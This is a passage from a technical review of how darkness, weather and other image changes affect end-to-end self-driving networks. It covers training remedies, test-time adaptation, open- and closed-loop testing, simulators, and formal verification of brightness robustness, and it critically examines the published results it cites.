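The worst conditions combined a change of season with a change from day to night. Moving from spring days to summer nights cut success by 81 per cent. That figure must come from a network trained on spring drives, and spring was the weakest of the three training seasons compared. Some of the loss may therefore reflect the training data rather than an interaction between season and darkness.

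The five factors give 96 combinations even with these coarse categories. A developer can't safely infer the result for an untested combination by adding or multiplying the losses from single factors.

### Do better features always give better plans?

A large encoder may be too slow for a car's computer. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) used large networks only during training. They trained a small encoder to reproduce how a large network relates different parts of an image and to match its overall description of the scene.

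A scoring planner called Rap* needed much less computation when it learned from DVGT, a network trained on driving data, than when it ran DINOv3 as its encoder. On a data-centre processor, it took 20 milliseconds instead of 65, and its EPDMS score was almost the same (83.7 against 83.8).

The study also compared five large networks and one with random weights as teachers. Map accuracy in the table measures how well TransFuser, a regression planner, draws an overhead map of the scene. TransFuser normally trains on mapping and object detection as well as planning, so the researchers tested it without those extra tasks too.

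| Teacher | Map accuracy | TransFuser EPDMS | TransFuser EPDMS, planning only | Rap* EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 83.6 | 82.6 | 72.8 |
| Random weights | 30.7 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 71.1 |
| DVGT | 39.1 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| VGGT | 38.6 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 79.4 |
| DA3 | 38.6 | 89.1 | 87.2 | 82.5 |
| DINOv3 | 39.4 | 88.8 | 89.1 | 84.9 |
| SAM3 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 84.0 |

All five trained teachers improved the plans, while the random one made them worse, so the benefit came from what the teachers had learned, not simply from an additional training task. But better perception did not reliably lead to better planning. DINOv3 gave TransFuser its most accurate maps and the lowest planning score of the five, though the five scores differ by only half a point. SAM3 barely improved the maps but raised the planning score by 5.4 points.

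The best teacher also depended on the planner. VGGT gave the highest score for the full TransFuser and the lowest for Rap*. Without the extra tasks, the teachers ranked in much the same order on TransFuser's planning scores as on the map scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra tasks compensate for a less suitable teacher.

Map accuracy is also a poor guide to safety at night. It averages seven classes, and for pedestrians the overlap between predicted and true positions did not exceed 0.2 per cent with any teacher. In some failures, the planner produced a more complete map but still chose a bad path.

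Learning from DVGT also raised scores in a closed-loop simulator by 2.7 to 6.4 points out of 100, although TransFuser's score fell slightly in the hardest scenarios. Zhang and colleagues did not test changes in lighting. Their small encoder keeps adapting to the driving images during training, much like the fine-tuned encoder that lost robustness in navdream. The small encoder may have learned DINOv3's useful features but not its resistance to unfamiliar appearances.

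### Adding night to the training data

A more direct remedy is to train on darker images. Mallak and Maalouf added rural night drives to the BLIP-2 network's daytime training data. The success rate on urban roads rose from 84.8 to 89.2 per cent at night and from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent by day, while the rate in the original conditions fell from 100 to 98.3 per cent. They ran about 100 episodes per condition, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

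Night drives cannot simply replace daytime ones. In the same study, changing from night to day reduced success by 67 per cent, more than twice the average loss when changing from day to night.

Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 4.8 points from increasing the number of recorded drives from 5 to 14 when both sets came from summer. Their headline gain of 11.8 points overstates the benefit of more data of the same kind, because it compares a smaller set from spring with a larger one from summer.

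Image generators can produce night scenes without new drives. *FrozenDrive* (2026) found that training on generated images clearly reduced planning errors on real night scenes from nuScenes. The benefit in rain was smaller. *Drive&Gen* (2025) added generated videos to the real training videos, which improved its planner in real rain, and at night when planning three and five seconds ahead.

Generated training images inherit their labels from the original daytime scene. If the generator erases a pedestrian, a detector trained on the image learns to report someone who is not there. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) therefore evaluates generated images on how well they preserve pedestrians' shapes as well as how realistic they look. Training on its images improved two detectors, but only on the dataset used to develop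 the method.

Planners face a less visible problem. The recorded path comes from someone who drove in daylight, so the planner may learn to drive at daytime speed in the dark. Real night drives avoid this, but they differ from day drives in traffic as well as light. *DarkDriving* (2026) offers a partial solution, with day and night images recorded on a closed test field from positions matched to within centimetres. The night images show real darkness, but a test field has less variety than public roads.

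Another approach is to brighten the image before it reaches the encoder. *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor* (2026) uses a generator to convert simulated night images into daylight ones for a detector trained only on daytime images. The generator performed better than networks designed to enhance dark images. However, if sensor noise has completely hidden a pedestrian, the generator must fill in that area without any evidence of what was there.

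Engineers can also design the network's structure around a known lighting change. For robots, *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes an encoder in which certain uniform changes in brightness only rearrange the feature maps. This holds exactly for those changes, but not for coloured light or light that falls on only part of the scene, such as a headlamp beam. Under those conditions, the features still drifted less than those of an ordinary network.

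### Using familiar situations to steady a planner

Unlike augmentation, which adds more kinds of image, regularisation adds a penalty during training that discourages erratic behaviour. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases the penalty on 7,168 learned examples, each linking a driving situation to a recorded path. The examples form 112 groups of 64, such as different kinds of left turn.

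For a new situation e, RoCA first chooses the most suitable group, then predicts a path:

p = w + K(e, B) K(B, B)⁻¹ D

Here, w is the group's average path, B is its set of stored situations, and D contains the differences between the stored paths and that average. K measures similarity and falls towards zero as two situations become less alike. If e closely matches one stored situation, the prediction is close to that situation's path. If poor light moves e far from all of them, K(e, B) approaches zero, the prediction moves towards the average path, and the estimated uncertainty rises. A large enough shift could still lead RoCA to choose the wrong group.

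Training penalizes the main planner for departing from this prediction, but less where the uncertainty is high. RoCA can be removed after training, so it doesn't slow the finished planner. Yasarla and colleagues tested RoCA with SparseDrive, an existing planner, on artificially degraded nuScenes images.

| Training | Low light: path error, collisions | Motion blur: path error, collisions |
|---|---|---|
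| Ordinary | 0.577 m, 0.145% | 0.729 m, 0.369% |
| Fine-tuned on degraded images | 0.547 m, 0.228% | 0.573 m, 0.118% |
| RoCA, no degraded images | 0.564 m, 0.129% | 0.671 m, 0.208% |
| RoCA, adapted to degraded images without labels | 0.531 m, 0.098% | 0.589 m, 0.146% |
| RoCA, adapted to degraded images with labels | 0.526 m, 0.090% | 0.541 m, 0.104% |

Plain fine-tuning on dark images brought the plans closer to the human driver's path but raised the collision rate from 0.145 to 0.228 per cent. RoCA also brought the plans closer to that path, and it lowered the collision rate to 0.090 per cent. However, these rates are based on few collisions, roughly 9, 14 and 5 in about 6,000 test samples.

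The low-light test also seems to have been too easy. Yasarla and colleagues report a path error of 0.65 m and a collision rate of 0.14 per cent for ordinary SparseDrive on undegraded images, so darkening the images apparently did not worsen its performance. Motion blur was a more demanding test, and RoCA cut collisions in that test by more than 40 per cent without any training on blurred images.

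### Adapting while driving

Developers apply all these remedies before the drive, whereas test-time adaptation keeps changing the network on the road. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adjust only the scale and offset values that follow normalisation, which make up about one in 10,000 of the network's parameters. The paper's text gives the share as 0.11 per cent, but its parameter counts imply a tenth of that. An update takes 20 milliseconds on average.

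No human labels the images during a drive, so in place of labels the method rewards confident perception and compares the car's current position with the position the planner predicted earlier.

Rewarding confidence alone can be dangerous. For a detection probability q, the method reduces the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Suppose a pedestrian in poor light has a detection probability of 0.4, which gives an entropy H of 0.67. Raising the probability to 0.9 or lowering it to 0.1 would reduce H to 0.33. Because 0.4 is below one half, a small update that reduces H lowers the probability, making the pedestrian less likely to be detected.

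The second signal and three safeguards limit such errors. The method maintains a moving average of recent parameter values, holds each new value within 0.005 of that average, and rejects any update that does not improve the earlier position prediction. In tests of UniAD, an end-to-end driving system, severe image noise raised the collision rate from 0.29 to 0.95 per cent. Adaptation reduced it to 0.72 per cent, reversing about 35 per cent of the increase. Without the rejection step, the rate was 0.96 per cent, slightly worse than with no adaptation.

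Across six driving systems, the average recovery was as follows.

| Image change | Path error recovered | Collision increase recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |

The brightness test lightened the images, so none of these figures measures performance in the dark. Performance worsened in some scenarios after adaptation. The method also depends on knowing where the car is. When Fang and colleagues combined motion blur with large errors in position and heading, UniAD's path error did not improve.

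The open-loop results may be too favourable because a human driver controlled the recorded car. Comparing the planner's prediction with the car's later position therefore gave the network information about what a competent driver had done. When a car follows its own plans, its motion can match a bad plan perfectly.

Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test on ten Bench2Drive routes. The overall driving score rose for all five systems. Collisions fell for three systems, two of them by a single route, and did not change for the other two. When the researchers had tried several configurations, they reported the one that scored best after adaptation, so a developer should expect smaller gains.

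Adaptation also changes the network after the developer has tested and approved it. Two cars that leave the factory with identical software could behave differently after driving through different weather. Crash investigators would need the network's exact parameter values at the time of the crash.

The limit of 0.005 does not prevent this, because the moving average can move by up to 0.001 per update. In the worst case, a parameter could change by 1 after 1,000 updates in the same direction, which would take just over eight minutes at two updates per second. Scale values usually start at 1, so this would be a very large change. The rejection step makes it unlikely but does not rule it out. Fang and colleagues reset the parameters after each nuScenes scene, which lasts about 20 seconds, so they did not test what happens over an hour of fog.

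A developer could instead set a fixed limit on how far the values can move from the approved ones, and restore the approved values after each drive. Assessors would then have a defined range of networks to test. The developer would still have to decide, without labels, when to start, pause and resume adaptation, a problem Fang and colleagues leave for future work.

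## Driving under altered light in simulators and on a real car

Fang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests on ten simulated routes, but most measurements of how lighting affects plans come from open-loop tests. In closed loop, a small error that is always in the same direction can do more harm than a large, brief one.

### How steering errors accumulate

Suppose a car with 2.8 m between its axles travels along a straight road at 30 km/h. If its front wheels point δ radians away from straight ahead, it follows an arc, and after s metres it is off course by roughly

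y = s² × δ ÷ (2 × 2.8)

A steady steering error of 0.5° puts the car 0.24 m off course after 1.5 seconds and 0.97 m after 3 seconds, because the deviation quadruples when the distance travelled doubles. A 5° error that lasts a tenth of a second leaves the car pointing 1.5° off course. If the network starts to steer back half a second later, the car has drifted only about 0.12 m by then.

Scores on recorded frames can rank these two errors in the wrong order. At 30 frames per second, the brief error affects 3 of the 90 frames in three seconds. Its mean squared error is 0.83, more than three times the 0.25 for the steady bias, even though the car can easily correct the brief error. The mean absolute error gives the right order, with 0.17° for the brief error and 0.5° for the bias.

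Feedback can also limit how far a steady steering bias moves the car. If a network steers back by 1° for every metre that the car is off centre, a bias of 0.5° can leave the car settled half a metre from the centre. But the network must have learned what the road looks like from there, and recordings of good driving include few such views.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks and tested them in the CARLA simulator, in an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between squared error on forward-camera recordings and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. For absolute error, the magnitude was 0.61. Adding images from cameras turned 30° to each side, which resemble the view from a car that has strayed, raised the magnitude for squared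 error to 0.77.

Brief errors can still be harmful. One network made a large steering error for a moment in a turn and crashed in every trial, while another with a similar average error completed most of its trips. Summing errors over successive frames, which should reveal a steady bias, predicted driving performance no better than absolute error did.

*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) tested three steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios, first on recorded frames and then in control of the car. The two tests disagreed in 152 of the 270 comparisons. In 150 of these, the network passed on the recorded frames but strayed too far from the lane centre when it drove. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° on every recorded frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m off centre when the network drove.

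Some of the disagreement may come from a lenient pass mark. A network passed the recorded test if its average error was below 2.5°, which the researchers equated with drifting one metre off course in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct for a car travelling in a straight line 2.5° off course. But if the front wheels stay turned by 2.5°, the formula above gives almost 4 m. More networks would have failed on the recorded frames with a stricter pass mark, though not the one whose error never reached 1°.

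Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which a developer could rely on the cheaper test with recorded data. None of the rules they found predicted agreement between the two kinds of test with a probability above 71 per cent.

### The same road should give the same steering

A tester who darkens an image usually has no correct steering angle to compare with the network's output. Metamorphic testing doesn't need one, because it checks a relation between two outputs. For example, a programmer can test a sine function without knowing any correct values by checking that sin(x + 2π) equals sin x. *DeepTest* (2017) applied this idea to driving by checking that the steering angle hardly changes when only the light or weather in an image changes.

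Since several angles may be safe, the rule needs a tolerance. *DeepTest* accepted an angle for the altered image if

(human angle − network's angle)² ≤ λ × the network's mean squared error on the original images

where the tester chooses λ. With λ = 5, a network with a typical error of 2° may be up to 4.5° off in the altered image, and one with a typical error of 4° may be up to 8.9° off. The worse network therefore gets the easier test.

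*DeepTest* made its fog and rain with photo-editing filters. *DeepRoad* (2018) instead trained an image generator on sunny driving footage and on online videos of snow and heavy rain, then counted the frames in which the steering changed by more than a set threshold. In snow, with a threshold of 10°, the steadiest of three networks had 334 such frames and the least steady, Autumn, had 11,635.

In rain, Autumn's steering changed by more than 10° in 5,279 frames, and the count was the same at thresholds of 20°, 30° and 40°. A network that was only less accurate in rain should have produced some changes between 10° and 40°. Autumn uses the apparent motion between frames, but the generator converts each image separately, so flicker between the generated frames may have affected Autumn more than the rain did.

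The rule suits steering better than speed, since a car should slow down on a wet road. Both early studies also used recorded frames, so they could count changes in steering but not lane departures.

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, moved the method into closed loop with PerturbationDrive, a software library that alters each camera image while a simulated car is driving. They tested 32 kinds of disturbance at five severities on ten roads, using two simulators built on the Unity game engine. In each simulator, they trained a small network to steer and control speed. They also tested a separate network that labels every pixel of a street image, scoring the overlap between its labels and the correct ones.

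| Disturbance | Runs completed, Udacity simulator | Runs completed, Donkey Car simulator | Label overlap (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.66 |
| Brightness | 92% | 96% | 0.66 |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% | 0.66 |
| Fog | 54% | 90% | 0.56 |

Fog caused many failures in one simulator and few in the other, while the pattern for contrast was the opposite. The simulators differ in their scenery and in how the car responds to steering, and each had its own trained network, so the table cannot show which of these differences caused the disagreement. A developer who used only one simulator would reach the wrong conclusion about which disturbance deserved attention.

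Further training on disturbed images helped in simulated darkness. In two night settings, "moonshine" and "starry", completed runs rose from 21 to 78 per cent. The headline result is a larger rise in the darkest setting, from 5 to 85 per cent, but the 5 per cent is probably a misprint. In every other setting, the percentages and failure counts fit a total of 14 roads. The original network left the road seven times in the darkest setting, so it would have completed 50 per cent of its runs.

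### Seventy-two disturbances on a real street

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended PerturbationDrive to a full-size Volkswagen Passat. They drove it at 20 km/h on a 450 m public street with three curves, no lane markings and parked cars jutting into the lane.

The car ran two systems in separate tests. The first was a small end-to-end network that turns a camera image into a steering command. It was trained on 150 drives along the same street and tested with 41 camera disturbances. The second was a modular system that groups lidar points into objects and plans a path around them. It was tested with 31 lidar disturbances.

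Testing had three stages. The researchers first applied each disturbance to a 128-second recording and measured how far the output moved from its undisturbed value. They then replayed recordings on the car's own computers to see which disturbances ran fast enough. Finally, they altered the live sensor data while the car drove itself. They began at the highest severity and lowered it after each failure.

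The table gives the results for light and fog, then for four other disturbances whose results show how poorly the recordings predicted the driving. Steering changes are in degrees of the steering wheel, which turns much further than the road wheels.

| Camera disturbance | Mean squared error on recordings | Largest steering change on recordings | Result on the street (severity 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
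| Brighter | 0.07 | 128° | Completed at 5 |
| Darker | 0.56 | 300° | Completed at 4, understeered at 5 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 82° | Completed at 5 |
| Fog | 0.48 | 243° | Too slow to run on the car |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 367° | Completed at 2, understeered at 3 to 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 76° | Collided at 5 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 168° | Oversteered at 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 141° | Completed at 2, oversteered at 3 to 5 |
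| Raindrops | 0.80 | 217° | Completed at 5 |

Sun glare was the most harmful of the lighting changes. From severity 3 upwards, the car turned too little in a bend and failed about halfway along the route. Darkening caused the same kind of failure, but only at the highest severity. Changing the contrast, which had stopped almost half the runs in the Donkey Car simulator, made little difference on the street.

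The high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and removes broad areas of light and shade, barely affected steering on the recordings, but on the street the car hit an obstacle after 96 per cent of the route. Raindrops produced eight times as much error on the recordings, yet the car finished the route with them at full severity. Across all the camera tests, error on the recordings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the street. None of the five combinations of disturbance and severity with the most error on the recordings was among the five under which the car failed most on the street.

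A correlation of 0.56 is still useful for deciding what to test first, but it is a poor basis for skipping a test, because the high-pass filter and pixelation would both have looked safe.

Individual results need caution because the researchers report one outcome for each severity, so a collision near the end of a run could be partly bad luck. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point to disturbances that hardly changed the recorded steering but coincided with a noticeable deviation on the street. With altered white balance, for example, the car averaged 1.02 m from its reference path. The same network averaged 1.18 m on the full street with no disturbance, so the altered white balance may not have caused the deviation.

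Lidar recordings were an even weaker guide to how the car would drive. With one method of thinning out the points, the system still found 74 per cent of the objects it had detected before, and the car completed its route at the highest severity. When random noise affected only the points on other vehicles, the system kept 97 per cent of its detections, but the car collided at all three severities. The researchers saw parked vehicles vanish for a few frames and then reappear. These gaps, which an average over the whole recording hides, may have kept the planner from settling on a path.

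The lidar system also collided at every severity of simulated fog, although darkness and glare in the camera image would not have affected it.

The camera results don't include fog because the software took 288 milliseconds to add it to an image, and a new image arrived every 33 milliseconds. Some detailed models of snow in lidar data took more than 20 seconds per scan. The researchers replaced several of the slow lidar models with simpler ones that remove distant points at random. Tests on a moving car therefore tend to use cruder simulations of weather than tests on recorded data.

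### Training on disturbed images

Lambertenghi and colleagues then made one copy of every training image with a randomly chosen disturbance and severity, and trained the steering network further on the originals and copies together. They tested the network's driving three times each in low sun, on a wet road, with raindrops on the windscreen and with mud on the windscreen, without adding artificial disturbances.

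Both networks completed all three runs in good conditions, where the retrained one stayed slightly closer to the reference path. The retrained network also completed the other 12 runs, while the original completed only one of them, on the wet road. In low sun, the original collided on every run, twice within the first 14 per cent of the route.

The difference is wide enough that 12 runs show the retraining helped on this street, but they do not show why. The retrained network had both more training and more varied images, and the study did not test a network given the same amount of extra training on undisturbed images. The retrained network also improved in good conditions, which suggests that extra training may account for part of the gain. Even so, training on disturbances that were often unrealistic prepared the network for real sun and water.

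All the driving took place on the street used to train the network, a route with no junctions or pedestrian crossings. The network, a 2016 design, controlled only the steering. At 20 km/h the car moves less than 20 cm between images, which leaves many chances to correct an error. A modern planner on a fast road could be more robust because it is larger and trained on more varied data, or less robust because it has less time to correct errors.

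The study also has no drive at night, and its "darker" images, like those of Richards, are only dimmed daytime images.

### Three ways to simulate light

A game-engine simulator such as CARLA builds the scene from shapes that artists have modelled and computes each pixel's colour from the surfaces, the sky and any lamps. Engineers can move the sun or switch on the street lights and repeat exactly the same drive. The engine also has the true position of every pedestrian, however dark the image. But it includes only the effects that somebody has programmed, so if the virtual camera has no sensor noise or lens flare, a night scene will be cleaner than a real one.

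A reconstruction simulator builds the scene from a recorded drive. In 3D Gaussian splatting, software fills space with a huge number of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until the view from each recorded position matches the original image. The result can look like the real street, but the recorded light becomes part of the colours, so a street recorded at noon keeps its noon shadows. VISTA, the simulator that Mallak and Maalouf used, has the same limitation.

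Generative world models produce new video instead. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that NVIDIA trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. It starts from a single camera image and a text prompt that sets the light, weather and time of day. At each step, the simulator supplies a simple drawing of the lane lines and boxes for other road users, updated for the car's last movement. OmniDreams turns this drawing into the next camera images, using its own recent images to keep the scene consistent.

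This lets an engineer turn a recorded daytime street into a night one and have the car drive through it. When the car leaves the recorded path, the images also degrade less than those from NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction simulator.

The four-camera version of the system generates 16 images at a time, so the policy could replan only every 533 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7.4 m in that time. This interval could distort a test of lighting. If darkness delayed the detection of a pedestrian by 0.2 seconds, the car might respond no later than it would have in daylight, or it might respond a full 533 milliseconds later.

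The images also become less realistic as the drive goes on. NVIDIA found that the statistical distance between generated and real video rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 268.4 in the last five. A car that starts to swerve after 18 seconds of simulated night may be reacting to the worse image quality rather than the darkness. A daytime run of the same length would help to separate the two causes.

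Waymo (2026) has built a similar model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can change the time of day or the weather with a written instruction, and the model generates lidar data as well as camera images. The lidar data makes the model more useful for testing Waymo's cars at night, but engineers also have to verify that generated fog weakens the lidar signal as much as real fog would.

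### Checking a simulated night against a real one

Engineers often judge simulated images by eye. *DeepRoad* assessed its snow and rain by how closely they resembled real footage. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco set their maximum severities just below the level at which they could no longer understand the scene. Judging by eye is a reasonable way to reject useless images, but people and networks do not respond to the same details.

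People rarely notice JPEG compression at moderate levels, but at severity 3 and above it caused the Munich team's car to oversteer. OmniDreams sends its images to the driving policy as JPEG files. Compression alone could therefore change the steering in a convincing night scene, and an engineer might wrongly attribute the change to the darkness.

A more direct check is to record a real road at night, recreate the same road and light in the simulator, and compare the same network's responses to the recording and the simulation. The comparison should cover whatever the safety claim depends on, such as the steering angle or the distance at which the network reliably detects a pedestrian.

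Suppose a network detects a pedestrian at 28 m on the real road and at 41 m in the simulated night. With the braking assumptions used earlier, a car at 65 km/h needs about 32 m to stop, so it would stop in time in the simulator but hit the pedestrian on the road, even if nobody could tell the two videos apart.

Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 simulated drives and found a real sequence with a similar steering pattern for 92 of them. They then measured how much each steering network's average error differed between the real and simulated images.

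| Network | Average difference in error | Pairs that differed by 2.5° or less |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.7° | 95.6% |
| Chauffeur | 2.0° | 66.3% |
| Komanda | 0.6° | 96.7% |

The researchers concluded that simulated images were a reliable substitute for real ones. The evidence is good for Autumn and Komanda but weaker for Chauffeur, which made larger errors on the simulated images in every pair that failed the test. The researchers suggested that Chauffeur relied too heavily on the texture of real images. Whether a simulator is realistic enough therefore depends partly on the network, and a developer who replaces the encoder should repeat the check.

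The tolerance was also generous, since a difference of 2.5° is as large as the total error the researchers allowed in their recorded test. Average errors can be equal even when the individual errors are in opposite directions. For example, a network may steer 1° too far left in the real images and 1° too far right in the simulated ones. Every real sequence was sunny, so the figures provide no evidence about simulated darkness.

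DarkDriving's matched day and night images could support a night version of this check. An engineer could use a generator to turn a daytime image into a night image, then compare the network's response to it with its response to the real night image from the same position. The headlamps and street lights in the two night images would also have to match.

Small differences accumulate in closed loop, so agreement on single images does not guarantee agreement there. NVIDIA therefore ran four driving policies through 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec. The policies ranked in the same order by total collisions and road departures in both simulators. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* presents this as direct evidence that the model is a faithful proxy for the real world.

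That conclusion is too strong. Three of the four policies were the same network with four, two or one cameras, so any reasonably accurate simulator should rank them in that order. The fourth was built from OmniDreams. The reference was another simulator, not a real car, and NVIDIA counted incidents only while the car was within 4 m of its recorded path. The results also combine all lighting conditions. Two simulators could rank four policies in the same order even if one greatly underestimated how often each policy fails at night.

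NuRec cannot serve as the reference for a daytime street that OmniDreams has turned into night, because it has no recording of that street in the dark. A developer needs real night drives for comparison. Waymo should be well placed to make that comparison, with nearly 200 million driverless miles on public roads, but its World Model announcement shows example scenes and gives no validation figures.

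## Proving limits over a range of lighting

A developer who tests a simulated car at ten levels of darkness learns how it behaves only at those ten. Brightness varies continuously, so the car could still fail at a level between two of them. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with rotation. A network that classifies an image correctly at 30° and at 30.00009° could still be wrong at an angle in between.

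Formal verification covers a whole range of lighting in one calculation. An engineer defines a set of inputs, such as every version of an image between two brightness levels. Software then uses the network's weights to calculate limits that the output cannot cross for any image in the set. These limits, called certified bounds, apply only to that set and to the property the engineer specified. Calculating them requires the weights, which outside testers such as IIHS do not normally have.

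### A proof by hand

A hypothetical network takes two pixel values from the earlier example as input, 0.60 for the coat and 0.35 for the road. The engineer models a change in brightness by adding the same amount b to both, where b can be any value from −0.2 to 0.2. The network has two hidden units, and the car brakes if the output is above 0.10.

h₁ = max(0, 2 × coat − road − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, coat + road − 0.95)

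output = h₁ − 0.25 × h₂

With 0.60 + b for the coat and 0.35 + b for the road, these become h₁ = max(0, 0.35 + b) and h₂ = max(0, 2b). Over the whole range of b, h₁ lies between 0.15 and 0.55, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4. The output therefore cannot fall below 0.15 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.05. This bound is valid but too low to prove that the car brakes.

The bound is loose because it pairs the lowest h₁, which occurs in the darkest image, with the highest h₂, which occurs in the brightest. One remedy is to split the range:

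- For b from −0.2 to 0, h₂ is zero and the output is at least 0.15.
- For b from 0 to 0.2, h₁ is at least 0.35 and the output is at least 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25.

The car brakes in both halves, so it brakes at every brightness in the range.

The other remedy is to keep b in the formula. Within this range h₂ is at most b + 0.2, so the output is at least 0.35 + b − 0.25 × (b + 0.2) = 0.30 + 0.75b. The lowest value of this bound is 0.15, which gives the same proof without a split.

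CROWN, a widely used algorithm, works in the second way. It encloses each hidden unit's nonlinear response between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network, a technique called bound propagation. The resulting output range can be wider than the true one but never narrower. If the range crosses the safety limit, the network may be unsafe, or the bound may be too loose. More powerful tools combine better lines with automatic splitting. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

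### Why small pixel changes do not describe night

Much of the research on verification uses a different set of images, in which every pixel may change independently by a small amount. If the coat and the road could each change by up to 0.2, the set would include an image with the coat at 0.40 and the road at 0.55. The output for that image is 0, so the car does not brake, and no method could prove that it brakes for every image in the set. But a change in brightness cannot produce this image, because it would have to darken the coat and lighten the road at the same time.

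The usual pixel changes are also far too small to cover nightfall. One benchmark in the 2025 contest lets each pixel change by 1/255, a single brightness level. In the earlier example, nightfall lowers the coat's brightness from 0.60 to 0.10, or about 127 levels. If every pixel could change independently by 127 levels, the set of allowed images would include some with no pedestrian.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, compared two altered copies of a handwritten digit. The brightened copy was at a distance of 17.16 from the original, and the copy with random noise was at 16.02. Any distance limit that includes the brightened copy therefore also includes the noisy one, although it is much less clear how a network should classify the noisy one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio instead replaced each pixel value p with αp + β, with limits on α for contrast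 and β for brightness, so that two numbers describe the change to the entire image.

### Earlier proofs for brightness and contrast

Mohapatra and colleagues wrote such formulas as an extra layer at the front of the network, so that existing verification software could handle them. They tested a small classifier of German traffic signs, with lightness measured from 0 (black) to 1 (white). When they treated the pixels as independent, they could certify an average change of only 0.0025. Using a single lightness variable raised this to 0.134, and splitting the range raised it to 0.332. A search for actual errors found them at an average change of 0.365, leaving only a narrow range undecided. Each check considered only one randomly chosen wrong label, so it did not rule out confusion with the other signs.

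*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) objects that this approach often gives loose or uninformative bounds. The criticism is fair for rotation, where Mohapatra and colleagues needed a very large number of pieces, but much less so for lightness, because pixel values change almost in proportion to it.

Airbus provided a more practical case, a prototype network that identifies aircraft, vehicles and people on a runway. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) added one input for brightness, which shifts all the pixels together, and used a single multiplier for contrast. They found the classifier much more sensitive to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. Even for this network of about 8,000 units, they allowed up to 80 hours of computing per image. They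 skipped about 60 per cent of the checks because a classification that withstands a large change in brightness also withstands a smaller one.

Images taken in real darkness are also noisier, so a certificate for brightness alone covers the easier part of the problem. Elboher and colleagues could combine noise with brightness but not with contrast, because their formula would then have multiplied two unknown quantities. Adding the noise after the contrast multiplication would avoid this, and would also be closer to what happens in a camera sensor.

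Many changes in weather have no simple formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives snow as an example and uses a learned image generator to define the set. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) apply a similar idea to steering with a method called SEVIN. One network compresses each greyscale CARLA image of 5,120 pixels into 8 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. They joined the decoder to the steering network, so the verifier had to check ranges for only 8 numbers.

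Two steering networks were checked against five requirements, such as never steering left in images that call for a right turn. Both met all five on unaltered images. The smaller network, NvidiaNet, failed one requirement with brightness between 80 and 120 per cent of the original, and failed the same one between 60 and 140 per cent. The larger, ResNet18, met all five in both ranges but failed two between 50 and 150 per cent, including the one about right turns. Each successful brightness check took less than a second, compared with three to five seconds for checks on the pixels themselves.

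The guarantee covers only images that the decoder can produce from the chosen ranges. If the decoder blurs away a faint lane marking, the proof does not cover how the steering network responds when such a marking is visible.

### Steering through fog, night and low sun

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, avoided both formulas and learned generators. They placed the CARLA camera at the same point on the road twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two images:

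x(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), with s from 0 to 1

A coat with a pixel value of 0.60 by day and 0.10 at night has a value of 0.35 at s = 0.5. All the pixels depend on s alone, so the verifier only has to cover the range of s.

They had first tried the standard formula for contrast in fog. It reproduced CARLA's fog images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's own. They had also tried real photographs of the same places, but these came from separate drives, so the viewpoint differed as well as the weather. CARLA's rain changes randomly from moment to moment, which a blend of two images cannot represent.

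The simulated car drove at a constant 20 mph on two roads, a highway loop and an urban main road with tighter bends. A network controlled only the steering, using one front camera. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained one network on clear images and another on all four conditions. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 hidden units, and the urban networks had 50,944 and 101,888.

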